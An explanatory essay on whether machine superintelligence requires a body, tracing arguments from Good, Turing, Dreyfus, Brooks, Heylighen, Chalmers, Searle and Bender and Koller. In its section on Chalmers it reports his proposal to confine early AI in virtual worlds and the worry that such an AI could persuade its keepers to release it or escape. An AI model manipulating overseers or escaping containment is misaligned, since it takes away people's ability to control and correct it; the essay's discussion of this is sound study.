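# Does machine superintelligence need a body? Embodiment as a barrier or a delay

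## What the objection says and what would make embodiment a barrier

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of machine that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who expect it think it will arrive quickly, because an AI good enough to design AIs could design its own successor. Some critics reply that a computer without a body cannot match human intelligence, let alone surpass it, because human intelligence develops in an animal that sees, grasps, walks, gets hungry and learns from the results of its actions. The usual answer is that engineers can build a body, simulate one or do without, so the lack of a body would at most delay superintelligence. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen pressed the objection against the philosopher David Chalmers in a well-known exchange, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks was still warning in 2025 that humanoid robots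 lack the sense of touch that skilled hands need.

In this dispute, embodiment means having a physical or simulated body whose sensors and effectors (the parts that act, such as hands or wheels) connect a system to its surroundings in a continuous loop. Embodied cognition is a family of theories according to which the body's interaction with the world shapes thinking, or is even part of thinking itself. A person can accept much of embodied cognition as an account of humans and still think it establishes nothing about machines.

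### Good's definition and the intelligence explosion

The modern idea of superintelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion"; many later writers call it the singularity. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also guessed that going from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence would be cheap, perhaps only doubling the cost.

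Good's definition mentions only intellectual activities, so on a strict reading, a machine that cannot do physical work could satisfy it. But his argument also moves from designing better machines to having them without accounting for the physical work in between. Somebody or something has to make the chips, wire them up and supply them with power. A better program requires little of this work, since writing the program comes close to building it. A better factory requires much more, so an objection about bodies is more relevant there.

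Good wanted the machine's artificial neural network to be "adequately integrated with its sensorium and motorium", and then it would learn from experience, by reward and punishment, much as a child does. He explained "sensorium" and "motorium" simply as input and output. A camera and a mechanical arm meet this weak requirement, and arguably a keyboard and a screen do too.

### Turing's two routes

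Good had worked with the mathematician Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. Donald Michie, another codebreaker who later built learning machines, remembered the three of them as a discussion club around Turing's idea of a "child machine", a simple machine that would become intelligent through education. Turing discussed whether this machine should have a body in his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*.

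Turing wrote there that one way to build a thinking machine would be to take a whole man and replace every part of him with machinery. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, "handling servo-mechanisms" and an electronic brain, which might have to stay in one place and control the body from a distance. It would need to roam the countryside to have a chance of finding things out for itself, and Turing admitted that the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in *Child machines* that some of his colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory joked that he was going to infest the countryside with a robot that lived on twigs and scrap iron. Turing thought that replacing a whole man was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but he rejected it as too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead to see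 what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing.

For a brain without a body, Turing suggested games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He doubted that a machine could learn languages, which seemed "to depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He was too pessimistic about feasibility, since language models now write fluently in many languages after learning from enormous quantities of text, without a body. Whether they understand what their words are about is a harder question, which fluency alone is not enough to settle.

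In a 2011 essay that he later posted as *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Rodney Brooks argues that Turing rejected the embodied route because it was technically impractical at the time. Turing's own words support this, and he never suggested that a machine could not have a body. Modern critics can cite his opinion that embodiment is the surest route to machine intelligence, but he did not prove that the disembodied route would fail.

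Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) also left the body out of his test for machine intelligence. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought typing had the advantage of drawing "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities ...". He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The child machine he proposed to educate would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes either. This did not worry him much, because he took Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as proof that education can succeed so long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

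Turing was less sure how to begin. He noted that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He said he did not know the right answer and that researchers should try both.

### Dreyfus, Brooks and Moravec

For decades, AI researchers mostly tried the abstract approach. Early AI programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus became the best-known critic of this work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus claimed that digital programs lack three things that human thinkers rely on: awareness at the fringe of attention, the ability to tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity. He devoted a chapter to the body in his 1972 book,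 *What Computers Can't Do*.

His argument there starts from perception. People recognise a thing by grasping the whole first, not by checking a list of features, and the whole determines what the features are. The same haze on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets a mouthful of milk briefly tastes neither. Dreyfus followed the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in treating this anticipation as a bodily skill, like the way a listener's body is ready for the next beat of a rhythm. The skill also carries over from one sense or limb to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or a glance. A digital computer has to start from definite details and build upwards, so Dreyfus concluded that it could never acquire such a skill, even if it were given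 wheels and manipulators.

Dreyfus qualified this in brackets, assuming that there was no reason in principle why someone could not construct an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. So the barrier, if there was one, applied to digital computers rather than to all machines. A summary of his views under the title *Mind Over Machine* likewise states that AI is not fundamentally impossible, but that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body and a society to grow up in, both more or less like ours.

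Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He mocked the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. More seriously, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that no algorithm could do the job. Dreyfus later granted part of this in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, accepting that a list of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. He still wanted the optimists to show how a programmer could either supply the human context of thought or safely ignore it.

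At least one case favours Papert. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that would take dictation, and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now take dictation. They use neural networks that learn from recordings rather than the hand-written rules Dreyfus mostly had in mind, so his criticism of rules may well still hold, but his claim that this sort of recognition needs a body looks doubtful.

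Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must have its internal representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and actuators, and that typed input and output are not enough. The robots he and his colleagues built at MIT had no detailed internal map because, he argued, "the world is its own best model", always up to date and complete in every detail for a robot that senses it often enough. His robot Allen worked in layers. The lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so it moved off when anyone came near. A second layer made it wander at random, and a third made it look for distant places and head for them. A later robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from the laboratory's offices. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, concluded that intelligence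 comes from the robot's situation, its sensors and its physical coupling with the world, as well as from its computing engine.

Brooks supported the hypothesis with the history of life. By the dates he gave, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason are "rather simple" once an animal has them. He also considered the opposite inference, that symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could start from there, but rejected it, arguing that robots built around symbols performed worse than his. That was a fair point about robots in 1990, but a weaker one about intelligence in general, because the time blind natural selection took to solve a problem is a poor guide to how long engineers will take,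 and because engineers can start from human writing, which evolution could not.

Moravec's paradox is a related observation, named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he remarked that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for so long that humans do them without effort and never notice how much work is involved.

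Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had made a similar point in the 1960s. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, he predicted that a flexible artificial "central nervous system" would be feasible long before comparably flexible senses, hands and legs. Dreyfus argued that if the higher forms of intelligence derive from the lower ones, the brain could not come first, and work on the limbs would be the only way to get it. Simon and Brooks agree that the bodily part is harder but draw opposite conclusions. So far events have followed Simon's order better than Brooks's, though Simon was badly wrong about the date. He expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

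### Three ways to need a body

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least three things, and many arguments on the subject go wrong by proving one and concluding another.

The objection can mean that intelligence partly consists in bodily interaction. On this constitutive reading, some thinking happens outside the brain, so removing the body removes some of the thinking. Robohub, a robotics website, cites the example of Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes together. Experienced players turn a shape on the screen to see where it fits, which is faster than only imagining the turn. But the player acts by pressing keys, and a program can do that too. The benefit comes from the loop between acting and looking, which doesn't require a biological body.

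The claim can also be that an agent needs a body while it learns to be intelligent, whether or not it needs one afterwards. Turing's proposal for a child machine with expensive sense organs fits this version, though he cited Helen Keller as evidence that a pupil can learn without much of the usual bodily equipment. Every human child has to go through this learning separately, but software can be copied, so developers might have to put machines through it only once. If one robot, or a thousand of them, had to spend years handling objects before a system understood the world, engineers could then copy the result to any number of computers that had never touched anything.

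Finally, an agent may need a body to use its intelligence. On this practical reading, a mind could be complete without limbs but would not get much done, like a brilliant engineer locked in an empty room. The agent would need only some way to affect the world, and a telephone line to willing people might be enough.

### Barrier or delay, and to which milestone

A barrier in principle is a requirement that no machine could meet with any amount of time and engineering. A requirement that machines can meet may delay a milestone but can't rule it out. Embodiment is a barrier only if the milestone can't be reached without a certain kind of body and no machine could ever have that kind of body.

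Critics tend to put nearly all their effort into the first of these claims. But robots already exist, so if any body with cameras and hands will do, proving that claim establishes only a delay. To show that embodiment is a barrier, a critic has to identify something about the required body that engineers could never supply. For example, the body might have to be alive, have components like those of a human being, or belong to a member of a human society. Dreyfus came closest to this with his remark about components, but in the same sentence he allowed that someone might build such a thing.

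Even if a milestone requires a body, that requirement may not delay it. Suppose everything else the milestone requires would be ready in year *A*, and a good enough body in year *B*. The need for a body then delays the milestone by *B* − *A* years if *B* is later, and not at all otherwise. For example, if *A* were 2035, the delay would be six years with *B* at 2041 and zero with *B* at 2033. The two dates may also depend on each other, since an AI that is very good at engineering could bring *B* forward.

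Whether embodiment is a barrier depends on which milestone is meant, and people who argue about "superintelligence" often mean different ones without noticing. For example, they might disagree about whether a system that can prove theorems no mathematician can prove is superintelligent if it cannot tie a shoelace.

If the milestone is superhuman performance at computer-based work, tying a shoelace is irrelevant because it is a physical task. Computer-based work means tasks whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, such as programming, mathematics and writing. This milestone is the closest to Good's "intellectual activities", and a body matters to it only if the system needs one to learn or to think.

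If the milestone includes beating humans at physical work, a system that can't tie a shoelace hasn't reached it, however many theorems it can prove. A body is then necessary by definition, but this doesn't support the critic's objection, because nobody claimed that a machine could do physical work like bricklaying without one. The open question is how long it will take to develop good robotic hands.

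A more demanding milestone is independence from human labour, when machines mine, manufacture, repair and generate power with no people involved. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI. A system that cannot handle a shoelace probably cannot thread a cable through a cramped housing either, and power stations contain many cables. The need for a body could therefore make no difference to theorem-proving, delay the automation of building sites by some years, and delay self-sufficiency by longer. People who call embodiment "just a delay" and people who call it irrelevant may both be right if they are talking about different machines.

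What, then, is a body supposed to supply? Critics name several things, and a machine might lack one of them and have the rest.

- **Meaning.** Words and internal symbols have to be about something. The connection between a system's symbols and the things they are about goes by the name of grounding, and on one view only sensing and acting can provide it.
- **Knowledge of the physical world.** A child learns that cups fall and water spills by living among cups and water. A machine may need the same experience to build a world model, an internal model that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to what it does.
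- **Manual skill.** Dexterity, the skilled handling of varied objects under the guidance of force and touch, may be impossible to learn from descriptions or pictures.
- **Goals.** A living body gets hungry and can die, so some things matter to it. A computer, on this argument, has nothing at stake and hence no purposes of its own and no sense of what is relevant.
- **The power to act and experiment.** Science and engineering involve pouring, cutting, measuring and waiting for results, and a mind that cannot do these things, or get someone else to do them, has to make do with what others have already found out.

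## The argument between Heylighen and Chalmers

Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness, but he has been interested in the intelligence explosion since graduate school in the early 1990s. In 1996 he defended the idea on Australian television in a discussion with Rodney Brooks, among others. Academic philosophers had mostly ignored the subject when Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Two years later the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium of 26 commentaries on the article. Chalmers counted about seven of the commentators as wholehearted sceptics, including Heylighen, who based his case on embodiment.

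### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. In his argument, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, means one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, on the condition that no "defeater" gets in the way:

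1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows a few centuries in all. He chose this scale to be cautious. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. War, a shortage of resources, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest could each do this.

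His main support for the first premise is brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in that it consists of parts that interact according to laws. He also argues that people will eventually be able to emulate this machine, and that the emulation will behave intelligently. He stipulates that only behaviour counts for this argument, so a critic who says that the emulation would understand nothing has not denied the premise.

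Chalmers also argues that because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He later gave this argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out in the symposium that intelligence might be extremely unlikely to evolve, and that any creature able to ask about it would still find that it had evolved on its own planet.

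Chalmers bases the second premise on methods that engineers can extend. Emulation is a poor example, because a more accurate copy of a human brain is still a human brain. Machine learning is a better example, since developers who reach human level by training a system can probably improve the training. Emulated researchers running on fast computers might also help find a method that can be extended.

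The third premise rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is at least *d* times as intelligent as its designers, where *d* is a fixed number greater than 1. After *n* generations the machines are at least *dⁿ* times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase and each generation gains 10 per cent, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers doesn't claim it is obvious that intelligence can be measured this way. He shows that the argument also works for a narrower ability, such as programming, provided that an increase in that ability brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design systems that have it.

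None of this mentions a body or requires the machine to exist inside a computer. Chalmers introduces confinement to a computer later in the article, as advice about safety. He suggests that developers create the first AI systems in virtual worlds, where they can study the systems before letting them act on the real world. Ideally, nothing would leak out of the virtual world and almost nothing would leak in. Leaks into it matter because an AI that knew about human psychology could talk its keepers into releasing it. He admits that this ideal is unattainable and that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape if it wanted to.

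### Heylighen's objection

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen (2012) argued that an AI confined in this way would never become intelligent enough for us to worry about its escape. The title refers to a thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a tank and feed it artificial signals.

Heylighen starts from the view that intelligence means adapting to one's surroundings, and that an agent adapts through high-bandwidth interaction with them, in which a lot of information passes in a given time. A person carrying a tray across a crowded room takes in a great deal through the eyes, skin, muscles and inner ear, and every step changes what comes in next. An AI confined to a computer has no such exchange, so he thinks it lacks what intelligence grows from. He doesn't think more processing power would make up for the loss.

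The obvious remedy is to put the AI in a robot. Heylighen accepts that better robot bodies are possible in theory, but he sees a hardware bottleneck. Developers can copy and revise a program at almost no cost, but they have to design, build, break and rebuild sensors and motors. He contrasts Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, with the robots of the time, which he puts at the level of a primitive insect.

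The gap between those two machines can support either side. Watson answered questions about the world without having moved through it, because people with bodies had already written the answers down. If the milestone is computer-based work, a machine may be able to get far by relying on other people's experience. The insect-level robots are better evidence if the milestone is physical work, though they only show what robots could do in 2012.

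Heylighen's last argument against the vat is about self-improvement. He argues that a closed system that keeps applying the same operation to its own results will tend to settle down, and he illustrates this with square roots. Starting from 100, taking the square root repeatedly gives 10, then about 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and 1.15. After ten steps the result is about 1.0045, and further steps only bring it closer to 1. He concludes that an AI improving itself with no fresh input would converge in the same way, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

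Heylighen still expects superhuman intelligence, but he thinks it can emerge "only in a distributed fashion", in a self-organising network of humans, computers and other technologies that he calls the Global Brain. In a later conference abstract, *Distributed consciousness*, he describes how people already rely on tools, symbols and other people to remember things and solve problems, and proposes that the internet could coordinate all of these into "a nervous system for the planet". This network has bodies because it includes everyone who uses it.

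### Does a closed system have to converge?

The arithmetic of the square roots is correct, but the convergence depends on the choice of operation. Squaring 100 repeatedly gives 10,000, then 100 million, and the numbers grow without limit. Squaring is as closed as taking roots, because it also uses only the previous result. Multiplying by 1.1 each time is closed too, and it gives exactly the growth that Chalmers's third premise requires. So being closed doesn't make a process converge. Heylighen needs a separate reason to think that self-improvement is more like taking roots than like squaring.

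A stronger version of Heylighen's worry is that the gains might shrink with each generation. Chalmers had already considered this under the name of diminishing returns, with an example in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations there are, those gains would leave the machine only about 21 per cent more intelligent than its designers, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

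Another commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, also raised convergence, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to the symposium, Chalmers answered that the argument rules out such a series by stipulating a minimum gain for every generation. That is a fair answer to the formal point, but a stipulation can't show that real machines will keep achieving the minimum gain. Chalmers acknowledged that he had no knockdown argument. He thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

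Chalmers answered Heylighen separately. As he understood Heylighen, the convergence comes from a lack of values, and the only reason to expect that lack is that values need a rich environment. An AI in a rich environment would therefore avoid the problem. This answer does not address the further claim that values also need a living body.

A closed system can't learn facts that it hasn't been given and can't work out, such as what is under a particular field in Belgium. How much this matters depends on the subject. A program that plays Go against itself improves without outside information because the rules determine who won, and a program that writes proofs can check them. In medicine or materials science, the answers have to come from observing the world, so a closed system would eventually run short of things to learn.

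But hardly anyone apart from Chalmers, in his remarks on safety, proposes to seal the system that completely. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then connect many of them to the internet. Chalmers's general argument doesn't require a sealed system either. Replying to another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, he insisted that an AI that can observe and manipulate physical processes isn't limited to what it could create from its own internal resources. Heylighen's objection therefore weakens the virtual-world proposal more than the premises of Chalmers's general argument. Chalmers had conceded in 2010 that an explosion inside a virtual world might be limited, but for a different reason, which is that the computer has to run the world as well as its inhabitants and so has less power left for thinking.

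Some reasons to expect self-improvement to slow down are stronger than Heylighen's, and one of them again involves the hardware problem. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He objects that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single example, that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person is much smaller than the difference between what each of them designed. This example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made and no bottleneck had appeared, so it can't show that high returns will continue.

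Thorstad's own argument from bottlenecks doesn't depend on any theory of what intelligence is. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires people or machines to mine materials, build factories, make equipment and generate a great deal of energy. Thorstad accepts that all of this could go faster, but finds it implausible that every part could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

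Heylighen's argument about a hardware bottleneck seems worth keeping in part, because a self-improving AI might think perfectly well without limbs and still have to wait for a chip factory. Good robots would shorten the wait. This is a reason to expect superintelligence to develop more slowly, but not a reason to think it can't develop. We would also need measurements to know how much a system could gain by improving its software alone.

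### Building the body in

Chalmers dealt with embodiment itself in a few sentences. He pointed out that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with information-processing. If bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, he wrote, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could extend the emulation to include the brain's physical and cultural environment. He accepted that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but thought the argument would otherwise still hold.

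This must be right if Heylighen's reason for requiring a body is bandwidth. Engineers can raise a machine's bandwidth by adding cameras, microphones, pressure sensors and faster motors, none of which has to be biological. Heylighen gives up the claim that embodiment is a barrier in principle by allowing that robot bodies could improve.

The simulated body is less straightforward, because one might object that it isn't a body at all, and that a brain in a vat remains disembodied however realistic its simulated surroundings are. According to Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and knowledge, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli conclude that anyone who really wanted to keep a brain in a vat would have to embody it, because the vat would end up as a substitute body. Downes is unimpressed by the point, since even the simplest version of the story already includes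 some mechanism that stands in for the body. Whether the point is new hardly matters for Chalmers's purposes. If a good enough vat is a body, a good enough simulation can be one too, and a successful brain in a vat would be a case of embodiment.

Heylighen's argument is stronger on computing power, because the rich environment he wants would take a lot of it to simulate. Chalmers had noted in 2010 that simulating something like an entire physical world would take enormous processing power, and had suggested a virtual world with fairly simple physics instead, with its inhabitants' minds running as separate programs. But a simple world has less in it to discover. Simulating water that behaves like water in every respect takes much more computation than simulating water that only looks right from a distance, and a learner trained on the second kind may wrongly predict how real water behaves.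 Chalmers's reply requires a simulated world that is rich enough, but nobody in the exchange worked out how rich that is.

A critic could still insist that neither kind of artificial body is enough, because a program, unlike a living thing, doesn't act for its own sake. On this view, installing an algorithm in a robot only makes the algorithm mobile. If the critic could show that intelligent behaviour depends on acting for one's own sake, that would be a barrier, at least for anything that runs on an algorithm. This claim is much stronger than Heylighen's, and the argument about bandwidth doesn't support it.

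### What "another century" means

Chalmers estimated the length of the delay in his reply to Arkady Plotnitsky, though not in the passage about Heylighen. Plotnitsky, a scholar of literature and culture, had suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers thought it more than likely that by the end of this century scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how these change. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and then "another century for embodiment and environmental interactions". This puts human-level AI at around the year 2300. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates and said they were not science.

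A century is a very long delay compared with the years or decades that people usually have in mind when they say that embodiment would only delay superintelligence. It is about the time between the first powered aeroplane and the early days of social media. The length of this delay matters to anyone who cites Chalmers as having shown that the body makes little difference.

But the number should also not be read as a forecast. Chalmers was defending the claim that AI will arrive within centuries, so he could grant his opponents a long delay, which made his conclusion safer. He was also considering only emulation, one of several routes to AI. If machine learning got there first, the delay would be shorter or would not matter.

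Chalmers's sum of the two durations also assumes that work on the body begins only when work on the brain is finished, which gives the longest estimate. In practice, roboticists have been building bodies for decades without waiting for neuroscientists. Suppose the brain model would be ready in 2200 and a suitable simulated body would take a hundred years to develop. If work on the body started in 2200, the delay would be a century. If it started in 2120, the body would be ready in 2220 and the delay would be twenty years.

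### Which premise the critics reject

Chalmers complained that Heylighen had expressed his scepticism without really engaging with the argument. The complaint is partly fair, since Heylighen doesn't explicitly say which premise is false. The most natural reading is that he rejects the first premise for any AI without a rich connection to the world, and the third for any AI that improves itself in isolation. It is less clear which premise, if any, the hardware bottleneck counts against. If the bottleneck is a shortage of resources, it is a defeater on Chalmers's definition. Heylighen could then be right about it without contradicting the conclusion, because Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters.

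The Global Brain is also hard to classify. Chalmers allows for enhanced human brains as well as machines built from scratch, and he includes "extended minds", brains whose technological surroundings do part of their thinking. He stipulates that these minds count as artificial, and as AI+ if they are intelligent enough. A network of people and computers that is more intelligent than any single human might therefore satisfy his definition. If so, the Global Brain, which Heylighen presents as an alternative to the singularity, would be one of the ways Chalmers thinks the singularity could begin.

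They would still disagree about what happens next. Chalmers expects biological brains, which are slow and limited by their architecture, to hold such a system back, so he thinks non-biological systems will eventually overtake it. Heylighen thinks the people are essential. When the economist Robin Hanson argued that economic and cultural growth would lead to superintelligence anyway, Chalmers replied that there was little reason to expect a gain as large as the one from mouse to human within a few centuries. The same doubt applies to a Global Brain that grows at the pace of human institutions.

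Among later critics, Ragnar Fjelland (2020), a philosopher of science at the University of Bergen, rejects the first premise. He argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, reviving Hubert Dreyfus's argument that computers are not in the world. This conclusion is much stronger than Heylighen's, and Fjelland's reason doesn't obviously support it. A computer in a rack may well not be in the world in the relevant sense, since it has no tasks there and nobody to work with. But a robot that has worked in a kitchen for ten years might be, and to exclude it Fjelland would need a further argument about what robots can never have.

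In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland also argues that an important part of human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words and so can't write it into a computer program. Few people can explain, for example, how they keep their balance on a bicycle. Like much of Dreyfus's criticism, this argument is very strong against hand-written rules and weaker against neural networks, which can learn from examples what no programmer could write down. Fjelland knew about deep learning, and held in 2020 that success at specific tasks had not brought general intelligence much closer. Language models that handle a wide range of tasks have since made that judgement harder to defend. The argument may still hold for tacit knowledge that leaves little trace in text or pictures, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

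The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more cautious. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident, the last of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. People who assume this tend to estimate the brain's computing power, work out when computers will match it, and expect human-level AI to follow once somebody writes the software. Mitchell argues that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and a common-sense understanding of the world, and that it isn't clear that anyone can separate reasoning from these.

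This bears on Chalmers's emulation argument, because a forecast that covers only the brain will come out too early if the rest of the body also contributes to intelligence. But Mitchell's title is about difficulty, which usually means a delay. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) cite her paper in *AI Risk Skepticism* when discussing the argument that superintelligence is too far away to worry about. They reply that methods for making it safe could take even longer to develop, so a delay would help only if people used the time to work on them.

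## Meaning: whether a system trained on text can understand what its words refer to

Chalmers's argument considered only behaviour, so he could set aside whether a machine means anything by its words. Many critics of language models think this question matters most. A language model learns from text, which consists of marks. The critics argue that someone who had only ever seen marks could never find out which marks refer to horses and which to uranium.

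It is easy to confuse the claim that a system without a body means nothing by what it writes with the claim that there are therefore things it will never be able to do. Only the second is an objection to superintelligence without a body, because Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it can do. Some famous arguments about meaning contain no prediction about ability.

### A dictionary with no way out

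In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. It explains Chinese words only with other Chinese words, so a learner who keeps looking them up finds only more characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult for an adult who already spoke another language, and probably impossible for someone learning a first language. The adult can guess from experience what the text is about, as codebreakers do when they guess that an ancient script is likely to mention kings, grain and taxes, but someone without a language has nothing to base a guess on.

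Harnad had in mind the rule-following programs that Dreyfus had criticised, which processed symbols only by their shapes. A programmer could see "horse" in the output and think of a horse, but the meaning came from the programmer's head, much as the meaning of a book comes from its readers. Harnad wanted to know how a system could have meaning of its own.

His proposed solution relied on the senses. The system would first form images of things, close copies of the shapes they cast on its sensors. It would then learn, probably with a neural network, which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and attach a name to whatever had those features. Once it had some basic words, it could learn others from descriptions. If it had "horse" and "stripes", for instance, it could learn "zebra" by reading that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

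On Harnad's own view, grounding is not a barrier in principle, because engineers can build everything his solution requires. He warned that plugging a camera into a symbol system would not be enough, since most of the difficulty lies in picking out the right objects in its images, but neural networks have been recognising horses in photographs for years. If Harnad was right, a machine needs some sensory contact with the world to get a basic vocabulary, and can learn much of the rest by reading.

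### Searle's room inside a robot

Harnad borrowed part of the problem from the philosopher John Searle, who was much less hopeful that a body would help. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he replies to the characters that come in so well that people outside take him for a native speaker, even though he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer would not understand Chinese by running such a program either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks in the room.

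Some critics replied that the computer should be inside a robot, where a camera and motors would causally connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered by putting the room inside the robot as well, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out make the robot move, but he does not know this. His work is the same, so he thinks he would understand no more than before.

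Searle's argument therefore doesn't support the view that machines need bodies. If he is right, a robot understands no more than a computer in a rack does, because the problem lies in relying on a program at all, and if his argument fails, it gives no reason to want a body.

His answer also depends on how the robot's camera works. In his story the camera's signals arrive as Chinese characters, which look nothing like what is in front of the lens. Harnad's system begins with images, and the shape of a horse in an image depends on the shape of the actual horse. Searle could reply that the man in the room might process the images too, by doing arithmetic on long columns of numbers, without knowing that they showed a horse. But many philosophers doubt that the man's ignorance shows that the whole system lacks understanding, because he is only one part of it, as a single brain cell is only one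 part of a Chinese speaker.

Whether or not Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, he grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He claims that a machine could do the job perfectly and still lack understanding. By the same reasoning, a machine could be better at mathematics than any human and still lack understanding.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) applied a similar argument to language models. They argued that a system with only linguistic form to learn from cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker is trying to convey, which usually involves something outside language.

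Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and replies in B's place. It manages small talk, but when an angry bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

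Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict a failure. Their octopus handles routine messages but breaks down over a new one that requires thinking about the world. Language models, however, can now give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. The comparison is a little unfair, since the octopus could learn only from two castaways' messages, whereas a language model has the equivalent of many hunting memoirs and survival manuals. A defender of the argument could say that the model is only recycling what people with bodies found out. This may be true, but then the model's failures will depend on what people have not written down.

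The defender could also give up the prediction and insist that the model means nothing by its words, however good its advice. The argument would then be no more of an obstacle to superintelligence than Searle's.

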